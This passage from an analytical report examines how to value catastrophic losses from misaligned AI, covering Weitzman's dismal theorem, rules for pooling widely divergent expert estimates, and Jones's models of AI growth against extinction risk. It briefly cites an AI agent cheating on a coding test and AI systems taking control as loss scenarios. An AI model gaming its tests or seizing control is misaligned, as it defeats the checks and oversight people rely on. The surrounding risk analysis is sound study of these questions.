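or about 1% of today's consumption when λ is 100 and 0.1% when it is 1,000. The expected value is now finite, but it grows without limit as λ rises. So the theorem's practical message is that the answer depends on a price for survival that nobody can measure.

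In Weitzman's numerical example, λ is 1,000 and a catastrophe that ends all life has a 0.5% probability. People would then give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. With λ at 100 and the same probability, they would give up 33%. The example doesn't need a fat tail, because all of the catastrophe's probability is on a single outcome.

### Replies about the value of survival

Nordhaus objected that the usual utility function leads to absurd choices. Suppose spending $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption on Earth. Under this function, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks when avoiding them would be ruinously expensive, so they must regard zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

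Pindyck (2010) agrees in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that marginal utility needs an upper limit, perhaps some multiple of the value of a statistical life. With such a limit, the expected benefit of reducing climate change is finite even if the temperature forecast has a fat tail.

He also shows that a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one. In his simple model, warming of *T* degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + *T*) of its normal level. He compares a thin-tailed exponential forecast with a fat-tailed Pareto forecast (index 4/3), both of which give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. When η is 2, his formulas give the following expected marginal utilities, compared with 1 without warming.

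| Marginal utility stops rising when consumption has fallen by | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% (5°C) | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 94% (15°C) | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

The thin-tailed forecast comes out higher in the first row because it gives more probability to moderate warming, with a 36% chance of at least 2°C against 23% for the Pareto forecast. If outcomes beyond 5°C are no worse than 5°C, their exact probabilities don't matter and moderate outcomes determine the result. This is important for AI because an analyst who concentrates on the tail may neglect common incidents that cost more in total.

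Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the objections to the theorem and finds the ones about utility the most convincing. But he thinks they replace a mathematical problem with an ethical one, because someone has to decide how bad a catastrophe is for society. Asking individuals may not be enough, because he shows that even if every person puts a finite value on disaster, adding up their welfare can still make it infinitely bad for society. This can happen because the most risk-averse people can dominate the sum, however few they are.

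The standard models also leave out population size. In effect they measure average welfare, so deaths that leave the survivors' consumption unchanged do not count as a loss. Millner prefers a rule under which a life adds to the total only to the extent that its welfare exceeds a chosen critical level. This rule gives catastrophes less weight in his analysis, and the critical level is another number that cannot be estimated from market data.

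### Replies about the tail itself

Critics also questioned whether the tail is fat. Nordhaus used ice-core records covering 400,000 years to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. A firm limit like that removes the infinity. Millner replied that a limit on temperature doesn't limit damage, since consumption could reach zero well before the temperature reached its maximum.

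Millner also found a weakness in Weitzman's prior, which treats all units of measurement alike, a standard way to express ignorance. Another standard method, which picks the least informative distribution in a different sense, gives an exponential prior and a forecast with a thin tail. Whether the theorem holds therefore depends on a choice between two methods that use no facts about the climate.

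Nordhaus looked for evidence of fat tails in economic history. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of ten-year periods. Wars and turmoil in commodity prices caused many of the largest falls. The estimated tail index was 4.2 for these disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply, because expected marginal utility would be infinite only if people were more averse to risk than they seem to be.

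If the probability of consumption falling below a fraction *c* of its old level shrinks as *c* to the power *a*, the expectation is infinite when η is *a* or more. Nordhaus took a typical index of 3 but put the threshold at 4, apparently because he used a formula for probability density with an index for cumulative probability. The correct threshold is less reassuring, at 3, or 2.4 for the worst disasters. The lower figure is well inside the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives for η in economic research. It is also very uncertain, and the most extreme observations behind it all come from Liberia. None of these cases involved the whole world collapsing at once, with no other country left to send aid.

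### Replies about policy

An infinite expected loss doesn't necessarily determine which policy is best. Nordhaus noted that the theorem doesn't include policy. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do, however large, is irrelevant to choosing between policies. Likewise, an AI safeguard should be valued by the losses it prevents, which may be a small part of the total.

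Other economists, whose arguments Millner reviews, pointed out that under the theorem only the first tiny unit of consumption sent to the future has an infinite price. If people could safely store a tenth of today's consumption, future consumption would never fall below that level, and with η at 2 an extra unit could never be worth more than 100 times its value today. People could still consume most of what they do now.

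But as Millner replied, nobody can store consumption with certainty against a climate catastrophe. Policies only change the odds, so the expected loss can remain infinite at every level of spending. In his example, consumption and the probability density of the temperature forecast both fall in inverse proportion to the square of warming, and welfare is finite only if η is below 1.5. He also points out that welfare can be infinitely bad without fat tails, because any positive probability of zero consumption is enough when η is 1 or more. A positive probability of extinction has the same effect unless the analyst limits how bad extinction is.

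Pindyck raises a problem that remains even when every expected loss is finite. If people would pay 10% of output to avoid each of twelve different catastrophes, the total comes to 120% of output. An estimate of what society would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe will therefore usually be too high if it ignores pandemics and nuclear war.

### Which parts carry over to AI

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The idea that applies most easily to AI is that uncertainty about the spread of losses raises the average, which doesn't depend on any utility function. The expert discussed earlier had a median of $10 billion. If that expert's 95% quantile is equally likely to be $100 billion or $10 trillion, lognormal curves give means of $27 billion and $68 trillion, which average $34 trillion. That is 67 times the mean for a 95%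 quantile of exactly $1 trillion, although the uncertainty is a factor of ten in each direction.

If the analyst estimated the spread from past incidents in the way Weitzman describes, the expected loss in dollars would be infinite with any finite number of incidents. This requires two assumptions. Losses must have no cap, and large and small incidents must come from the same distribution. If the analyst sets a cap at the price of extinction, the mean becomes finite and depends on that price, much as Weitzman's result depends on λ. (A value of $10 million per life is about 640 times world output per head, which lies between the two values of λ in his example.)

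It is doubtful that all losses from misaligned AI follow a single distribution. An AI agent that cheats on a coding test wastes some computing time, and a thousand such cases may not help us estimate whether a far more capable system could take control of a country. Millner similarly saw no good reason to believe that one unknown scale governs the growth of consumption under climate change. If a takeover differs in kind from today's incidents, it is better to give it a separate probability than to treat it as the far end of a curve fitted to small losses.

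The argument from infinite marginal utility applies only to events that could destroy nearly all consumption, so it is irrelevant to a failure that costs even a few trillion dollars. It does apply to extinction, but Nordhaus's and Pindyck's objections reduce it to the question of how much survival is worth. Under the theorem, there would also be no loss if AI systems took permanent control while people stayed rich.

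Weitzman's list of nightmare scenarios includes "runaway computer systems" alongside asteroids and pandemics, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as an exotic possibility. In 2009 Weitzman thought climate change was more worrying than the other scenarios because people knew so little about its worst outcomes, whereas for asteroids they had data on orbits and past collisions. By that standard, misaligned AI now looks at least as worrying as climate change did then, because nobody has observed a large loss from it and there is no record like the ice cores to help bound how large one could be.

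Weitzman adds that the shape of the tail matters much less when a risk can reach only a small part of what people own. That may be true of a faulty agent confined to one company's accounts, but a fault in a shared system could reach much further. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, say that three providers supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses in many places at once. They estimate that, in the worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover.

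The report also cites signs that the tail is getting thicker, comparing invented refund policies in 2022 with lawsuits over wrongful deaths in 2025. This is weak evidence about the tail index, because the worst case on record tends to get worse as incidents accumulate. At an index of 0.5, ten times as many incidents would make the largest loss about 100 times bigger, even if AI had not become any more dangerous.

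## Combining experts who disagree by factors of a thousand

Suppose five experts estimate the expected loss from misaligned AI over the same period, using the same definitions and the same value per life. They answer $10 billion, $100 billion, $1 trillion, $10 trillion and $1,000 trillion. Analysts who need one figure have to combine, or pool, these answers, and the result depends heavily on the method they use.

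| Pooling rule | Combined expected loss |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $202 trillion |
| Arithmetic mean without the highest and lowest answers | $3.7 trillion |
| Arithmetic mean without the highest answer | $2.8 trillion |
| Geometric mean | $1.6 trillion |
| Median | $1 trillion |

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together, which is the same as writing each answer as a power of ten and averaging the exponents. The arithmetic mean comes almost entirely from one expert's answer, and would still be $200 trillion if the other four had all answered zero.

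### Rival theories or noisy readings

The arithmetic mean is the right rule if we think that one of the five experts is correct and have no idea which. There is then a one-in-five chance that the expected loss is $1,000 trillion, a one-in-five chance that it is $10 trillion, and so on. In trillions of dollars,

$$E[L] = \sum_{i=1}^{5} P(i \text{ is right}) \times E[L \mid i \text{ is right}] = \frac{0.01 + 0.1 + 1 + 10 + 1000}{5} \approx 202$$

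This suits a panel whose members hold rival theories, for example about whether advanced AI systems will tend to seek power.

The geometric mean suits a different situation, in which the experts are all estimating the same quantity imprecisely. If each expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the errors tend to cancel when we average the logarithms of their estimates. The best estimate of the middle is then $1.6 trillion.

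Even so, $1.6 trillion is too low for an expected-value calculation. Five estimates this far apart leave the true figure uncertain by a factor of about seven in each direction. A lognormal distribution with that spread and a median of $1.6 trillion has a mean of about $11 trillion. This calculation assumes that the typical size of the experts' errors is known. If the analyst has to estimate it from the five answers, the mean becomes infinite, much as in Weitzman's theorem. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for people who read the same papers.

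Real panels probably involve both kinds of disagreement. The two camps in Rosenberg and colleagues' project still disagreed after eight weeks of argument, which looks more like rival theories than noise. Some of the differences within each camp may just be noise.

If the experts hold rival theories, the analyst should calculate a final result from each expert's estimate and then average the results. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and the two are equally likely to be right. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is 99.5% by the first estimate and about 5% by the second, which averages to 52%. Averaging the annual chances first gives about 5% a year, which compounds to 93% over 50 years and is far too high.

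### Averaging whole curves

When experts provide full distributions, an analyst can average them in two ways. *Probability averaging*, also called the linear opinion pool, takes each size of loss and averages the experts' probabilities of exceeding it. *Quantile averaging*, or the Vincent method, takes each probability and averages the losses the experts assign to it. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* notes that both produce a valid distribution.

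Suppose one expert thinks the loss will be between $1 billion and $3 billion, another thinks it will be between $7 billion and $9 billion, and each considers every value in their range equally likely. Probability averaging gives a 50% chance to each range and no chance to anything in between. Quantile averaging gives a single range from $4 billion to $6 billion, which both experts had ruled out. Quantile averaging makes sense if the experts are misjudging the same quantity in opposite directions, but not if one of them is right.

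Weather forecasters have a good reason to average quantiles. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* combines models whose ranges are already well calibrated, and finds that mixing their probabilities instead produces a distribution that is too wide. Forecasters can check each model against past weather, but nobody can check an expert's range for AI catastrophes in this way, so an analyst has less reason to think that mixing the experts' probabilities makes the distribution too wide.

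These two methods give the same expected loss, because the mean of either pooled curve is the arithmetic mean of the experts' own means. For our panel, it would be $202 trillion. But an analyst whose chart has a logarithmic axis may average the quantiles on that scale instead. If the five experts' curves are lognormal and equally wide, this lowers the pooled mean by a factor of more than 100, to $1.6 trillion.

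### The geometric mean of odds

For a yes-or-no event, many forecasters prefer to average odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With *N* experts, the pooled odds are

$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/N}$$

and the pooled probability is *o*/(1 + *o*). For experts who say 10% and 0.1%, this gives about 1%, while the arithmetic mean gives about 5%. If the more sceptical expert switches to 0.01%, the geometric result drops to 0.33% but the arithmetic mean hardly moves. People who like the geometric rule count this in its favour, since the sceptic may have had good evidence for the change.

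One very low answer can dominate a geometric mean. If one expert says that a catastrophe is impossible, the pooled probability is zero, whatever everyone else thinks. Dollar estimates are also sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest of our five experts had said $10 million instead of $10 billion, the geometric mean would have fallen from $1.6 trillion to $0.4 trillion, while the arithmetic mean would still have been $202 trillion.

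The main theoretical argument for averaging odds is that the order of pooling and updating on new evidence doesn't affect the result. Suppose a test comes back with a result that both experts agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Averaging their odds gives 9.5% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 35% and updating first gives 27%. Defenders of the arithmetic mean reply that the test result is also evidence about the experts. The one who said 10% had given the result a higher probability and so now deserves more weight. With the weights adjusted for this, both orders give 35%.

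*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and doesn't know which to trust, should use the plain average, 5.5%.

For a loss distribution, averaging odds has a more practical problem, because with more than two outcomes the result depends on how the survey divides them. Suppose two experts both give catastrophic harm a 10% chance, but one gives 80% to no harm and 10% to serious harm, and the other gives the reverse. If their odds are averaged for "catastrophe" against "no catastrophe", the result is 10%. If the geometric mean is taken for each of the three levels and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%, catastrophe gets 15%, even though both experts said 10%. The arithmetic mean is 10% in both cases.

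### Ignoring some experts or giving them less weight

The median depends only on the middle answer. If our two highest experts had both said $1 quintillion, the median would still be $1 trillion. This protects the result from mistakes and exaggeration, but it discards whatever those experts knew.

Trimming assumes that extreme answers are more likely to be errors than insights. That may be true of a short questionnaire such as Pindyck's, where trimming greatly changed the carbon price. In this panel, trimming one expert from each end affects the mean loss very unevenly. Removing the highest estimate lowers the arithmetic mean from $202 trillion to $2.8 trillion, while removing the lowest raises it only to $253 trillion.

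Analysts can also cut off the tail when they decide how to store the answers. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, which compares three ways of pooling epidemic projections, teams submitted 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. For probability averaging, values outside that range were given zero probability. This may be reasonable for weekly cases, but an expert who gave human extinction a 0.9% chance would add nothing to the pooled extinction risk in this format.

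A less drastic option is to weight the experts. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* sets out the general form, in which each prediction gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1 for an arithmetic average. Cooke's calibration questions are one way to set the weights. For our panel, the result depends almost entirely on the weight given to the expert with the highest estimate.

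| Weight of the highest expert | Combined expected loss |
|---|---|
| 20% (equal weights) | $202 trillion |
| 5% | $53 trillion |
| 1% | $13 trillion |
| 0.1% | $3.8 trillion |
| None | $2.8 trillion |

The other four experts share the remaining weight equally. An analyst would have to be very sure that this expert is wrong to justify a weight of 0.1% instead of 1%, and a test with ten or twenty calibration questions can't provide that confidence.

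### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

Researchers have argued about this choice using real survey answers. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, estimated the chance that an out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation. The foundation put this probability at about 15% and said that an estimate of 3% would greatly change its plans.

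Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps, following a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and asked them for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use such AI | 97.2% |
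| Aligned systems much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gains the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the overall probability, the average was 23.2%.

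He then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to estimate the number of alien civilisations. To simulate each of 5,000 worlds, a computer picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. A single low answer makes the risk in a world low, and high answers at other steps can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the worlds and at least 50% in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of the odds across all the worlds was 1.6%.

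Critics objected to the last step. If we face one of these worlds and don't know which, the overall probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, about 9.6%. About 7.6% of the worlds had a risk above 35%, and those alone contribute more than 2.6 percentage points, so the total can't be 1.6%.

Suppose a $30 billion safeguard would prevent a $1 trillion loss, and the chance of that loss is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The safeguard is worth about $50 billion at the arithmetic mean of 5%, but only $10 billion at the geometric mean of 1%. Over 1,000 such decisions, buying the safeguard every time would cost $30 trillion and prevent about $50 trillion of losses, so rejecting it on the basis of the geometric mean would forgo a net gain of about $20 trillion.

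Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and that any single average hides the result he cared about. He compared the problem to buying a house with a 10% chance of fire each year. If the buyer learns that houses wired by one careless electrician have a 50% risk and all others 1%, the buyer should find out who did the wiring. He thought funders should likewise spend more on learning whether the world is high-risk or low-risk.

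The critics are right about the number, but Bates is also right that the spread can matter for what to do next, though only if the simulated worlds correspond to something people could find out. A respondent who answers 50% may think a step is as unpredictable as a coin toss, or may think it is either almost certain or almost impossible but not know which. Both views produce the same survey answer, so the 5,000 worlds mostly show how much the respondents disagree.

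The simulation also mixed answers from different people. If an optimist says 20% at every step and a pessimist says 90%, their overall probabilities are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Picking one of their two answers at random for each step gives an average of only 2.8%. When a commenter raised a similar point, Bates compared the results with and without mixing.

| How the six answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
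|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Some people skipped questions, so the two rows are not perfectly comparable. The lowest answers also had a large effect. Bates found that removing the lowest tenth at each step, about four people, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to around 7%.

### Tests on forecasts that have resolved

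The geometric mean of odds does rather well on ordinary forecasting questions. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. An extremised version, which pushes the pooled probability further from 50%, was more accurate still.

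A later analysis of 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found the same order. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Pooling rule | Recent forecasts count more | All forecasts count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy about twice as much as switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean. Metaculus's own algorithm, which also uses forecasters' track records, did better than all of these rules, scoring 0.110 on the 722 questions where it was available.

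Part of the geometric mean's advantage may come from which forecasters were studied. The geometric mean usually gives more extreme probabilities than the arithmetic mean, which helps if a group is underconfident. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards.

Extremising could be badly wrong for AI catastrophes. Suppose two experts start from a 1% chance, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence that justifies raising it to 10%. Someone who had seen both pieces would say 55%. Any average of the two experts' estimates is 10%, and raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5, a typical amount of extremising, lowers the answer to 3.6%. This happens because extremising moves probabilities away from 50%, when here it should move them away from the 1% starting point.

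These tests also have little bearing on rare events. The Metaculus analysis used whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so it can't show which rule is best when one expert says 0.1% and another says 0.001%. As with calibration tests, even 847 questions would be too few to check probabilities that small.

More data would help with that problem, but scoring whole loss distributions raises another. Researchers compare distributions with *proper* scoring rules, which, like the Brier score, reward honest answers. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019), Brehmer and Strokorb proved that no proper scoring rule can clearly distinguish different tails. A forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score as close as you like to the correct forecast's. A pooling rule could therefore score almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the losses that make up most of the average.

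*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) discusses using many scoring rules at once, since two forecasts that score alike under one rule may score differently under another. But it suggests that this would probably not be useful if it showed only whether a forecast's tail is correct, and not which of two imperfect forecasts is better. That limitation matters here because every pooled forecast of AI losses will be imperfect. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that even suitable scores can require large samples when the events are rare.

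### Showing each expert's distribution

Resolved forecasts can't show which rule is best for the tail, so a survey should publish each expert's distribution before combining any of them. Readers can calculate every average in this section from the five separate answers, which they couldn't recover from the $202 trillion average alone. That average also describes the panel poorly, since it is 20 times the second-highest estimate and a fifth of the highest.

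Separate estimates can settle a decision without pooling. A safeguard that halves the expected loss and costs $4 billion is worth buying under all five estimates. If it costs $2 trillion, it is worth buying only under the two highest, and the decision depends on how much weight those two experts deserve. Readers can then examine those experts' reasons, if the survey collected them.

Each expert's probability and cost estimates should stay together, as the difference between 17.3% and 9.6% in Bates's survey shows. Taking the median of each separately would lose the connection between them.

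Publishing individual answers from a panel of nine may let colleagues guess who gave the highest estimate, and experts who expect this may answer more cautiously. The organisers can remove names and job titles, or ask for consent before the survey starts. With hundreds of experts, they can show all the curves as thin lines on a chart and put the raw data in a separate file.

Some users will still need a single number, for instance to enter in a budget. If they accept that any of the experts could be right, that number should be the arithmetic mean, with its weights stated. The report should print it alongside the mean without the highest expert's estimate. For this panel, the two means would be $202 trillion and $2.8 trillion, so readers would know that they most need to check the highest expert's reasoning.

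## How much prevention an elicited loss can justify

A large expected loss doesn't by itself justify a large budget. If misaligned AI has an expected cost of $1 trillion and no programme would reduce it, the right amount to spend is zero. If the expected cost is only $10 billion but a $1 billion programme would halve it, the programme saves five dollars for every dollar spent. The expected-value rule is to keep spending as long as another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar. With *x* for the amount spent, the best budget is the one at which

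$$-\frac{dE[L]}{dx} = 1$$

An expert who estimates the expected loss under today's safeguards has given one point on a curve, but the rule needs the slope of that curve. Surveys rarely ask for it. (If the expected loss is infinite, as under Weitzman's theorem, the rule gives no answer at all.)

### A break-even test for the Delphi panel's precautions

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is a partial exception, because the same experts answered with and without new precautions. Their mean probability of a catastrophe from misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%. That 8-point fall is worth $8 billion if each catastrophe costs $100 billion, and $800 billion if each costs $10 trillion.

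A set of precautions that achieves the whole fall for less than $8 billion, spent worldwide over five years, is therefore worth buying at either value, and can be approved without settling how bad the worst catastrophes are. If the same fall costs $50 billion, the precautions are worth buying only if the average catastrophe costs more than $625 billion. If it costs more than $800 billion, they are not worth buying at either value.

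The same arithmetic shows how far a programme has to lower the probability to pay for itself.

| Cost of the programme | Fall needed if a catastrophe costs $100 billion | Fall needed if it costs $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 point | 0.01 points |
| $8 billion | 8 points | 0.08 points |
| $50 billion | 50 points | 0.5 points |
| $800 billion | Never pays | 8 points |

A package can pass this test and still be too big. Suppose the first $2 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 7 percentage points and another $5 billion lowers it by 1 more. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the $7 billion package reduces expected losses by $8 billion, but its last $5 billion accounts for only $1 billion of that reduction. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the last point is worth $100 billion, which justifies the extra $5 billion. The first $2 billion is worth spending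 in either case, so the tail affects only how much more to spend.

The $8 billion is also uncertain. If the panel overstated both probabilities tenfold, the lower value of the precautions would be $0.8 billion. But the precautions would probably reduce other risks too, which would raise their value. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities fell by more than 9 points, although an analyst can't simply add that to the 8 because the two categories overlap.

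The survey's worst flaw for setting a budget is that it didn't specify which measures counted as "pragmatic" precautions or what they would cost. It would be more useful to name one measure, such as outside testing before every major release, state its cost, and ask experts for the probability of each level of harm with and without it.

### Growth against extinction

Prevention can also mean not using the technology, and then the cost is whatever good the technology would have done. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models this choice. In his first version, society runs an advanced AI for *T* years. Consumption grows at rate *g* while the AI runs, and each year brings a probability δ of extinction, so humanity survives with probability *e* to the power −δ*T*. People should stop when

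$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For the United States he estimates it at about 6, since a year of life is worth $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person. Suppose the AI adds 10% to consumption each year and carries a 1% yearly risk. The expected loss from running it for another year is 1% of 6 years of consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so people should keep running it. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when it reaches 10 years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and they should never switch the AI on.

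When they stop depends on η, the measure of risk aversion that also appears in Weitzman's theorem. If η is 1, so that every doubling of consumption is worth the same, they run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

In the second version, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and AI can save lives as well as raise incomes. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk that would be worth taking.

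| Risk aversion (η) | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When η is above 1, there is a limit to how good a year of life can be, however much people consume. Even infinite consumption would only raise the 4.9% in the table to 7.1%. This limit doesn't apply to the value of living longer. A person who escapes cancer and a person who escapes extinction both gain the same thing, more years of life, so a large medical benefit can outweigh a large risk.

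Expected welfare in the model is proportional to the chance of survival, so only the mean of a panel's probabilities matters here. The latest AI Impacts survey had a mean of 18.3% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. If we count all of that as extinction and set η at 2, the model implies that society should refuse AI that brings only growth but accept AI that also halves the death rate. At the 0.12% given by the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, society should accept AI in both cases. At the survey's mean, the decision therefore depends on how much AI-driven medicine would lower the death rate, which none of these surveys covered.

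Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects death rates. With less discounting, η at 2 and infinite consumption as the benefit, the cutoff drops to about 3% if death rates stay the same but rises to 91% if AI halves them, because all later generations would live longer too. Jones concedes that his approach treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the extinction risk worse, which implies lower cutoffs than his.

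### What a year of delay gives up

In practice, the choice is rarely between building advanced AI now and never building it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause for safety work to the model, and also economic growth that doesn't depend on advanced AI. Such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people who wait still get richer.

The equations in the second version can also show how much a pause must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose η is 2 and adopting AI today carries a 3% risk of extinction. If AI brings only faster growth, a one-year delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by about 0.14 percentage points. If AI would also immediately halve the death rate, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, mostly because an extra 0.5% of the population, or 40 million people worldwide, would die during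 the year.

The 0.6 is probably too high. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying, but most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would kill children as well. Waiting therefore loses fewer years of life than the death count suggests. New medicines would also take years to reach patients. Still, the comparison rightly puts deaths from delay and deaths from AI in the same unit. A survey that asks only about losses will always make delay look harmless. Asking the same experts for a distribution of the benefits would correct this.

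### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones then assumed that AI will be developed anyway and asked what society should pay to make it safer, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). His starting point was Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In the model, a one-time risk of extinction strikes at the end of a period of about ten years. A person with income *y* who spends *x* on safety chooses *x* to maximise

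$$u(y - x) + (1 - \delta(x))\,\beta V$$

where *V* is the value of the life that remains after the danger has passed and β discounts it. The risk falls with spending according to

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes that share. Jones derives α from a more intuitive number, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent one year's GDP. To allow for uncertainty, he ran the model 10 million times, drawing each parameter from a range in which every value was equally likely.

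| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk strikes | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones chose these ranges himself rather than eliciting them from experts. The top of his range for the risk is well below the survey averages. His ranges for effectiveness cover nearly everything from useless to perfect, because there is hardly any evidence on effectiveness.

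In the baseline, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. The average across the simulations is 8.1%, and the best budget is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs. In a third of runs it is zero, typically because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. These figures place no value on future generations. In slides for the paper, Jones said that spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP, was straightforward to justify.

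These budgets seem too high by the expected-value rule. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses up almost 1.6 years of GDP, and in the model it cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The life that extinction would take away is worth about 120 years of consumption per person, after allowing for ageing and discounting. A cut of a third of a percentage point is therefore worth about 0.4 years of GDP, a quarter of what it costs. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The equation for the best budget sets the safety bought by ten years of spending against the consumption given up in one year. (The paper's opening calculation, which arrives at 5% of GDP a year, does spread the total over the whole period.)

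If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar spent on prevention in the baseline case returns only about 42 cents in safety benefits, and the best budget is zero. By a rough calculation, the best budget is also zero in more than four fifths of the simulated cases.

The model doesn't justify large budgets under the baseline, which assumes a 1% risk and counts only the lives of those who pay, but changing either assumption can justify them. If only the risk changes, the first dollar breaks even at about 2.4%, and at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the best budget is again 8.3% of GDP a year. If the risk stayed at 1% and the United States paid alone but valued all eight billion lives at the OECD's world average of $2.7 million, the benefit would be about six times as large, enough to justify spending.

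### When slower adoption is better

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might be harmful. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, which arrives at a rate λ per year. When the disaster happens, each sector that has switched has a probability κ of being unable to go back, and every sector still using the new technology suffers damage. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

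A sector should switch only if its potential damage is below a threshold *L*, measured as a multiple of what the sector produces with the new technology. When the two technologies start out equally good, and *q* is the logarithm of the new one's lead since then,

$$\frac{L - 1}{\rho - g_N} = \frac{1 - e^{-q}}{\mu\lambda\kappa} - \frac{e^{-q}}{\rho - g_O}$$

where ρ is the discount rate and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. The first term on the right is the immediate gain from switching divided by the chance per year of getting stuck with a disaster. The second is the old technology's future output, which a stuck sector would lose.

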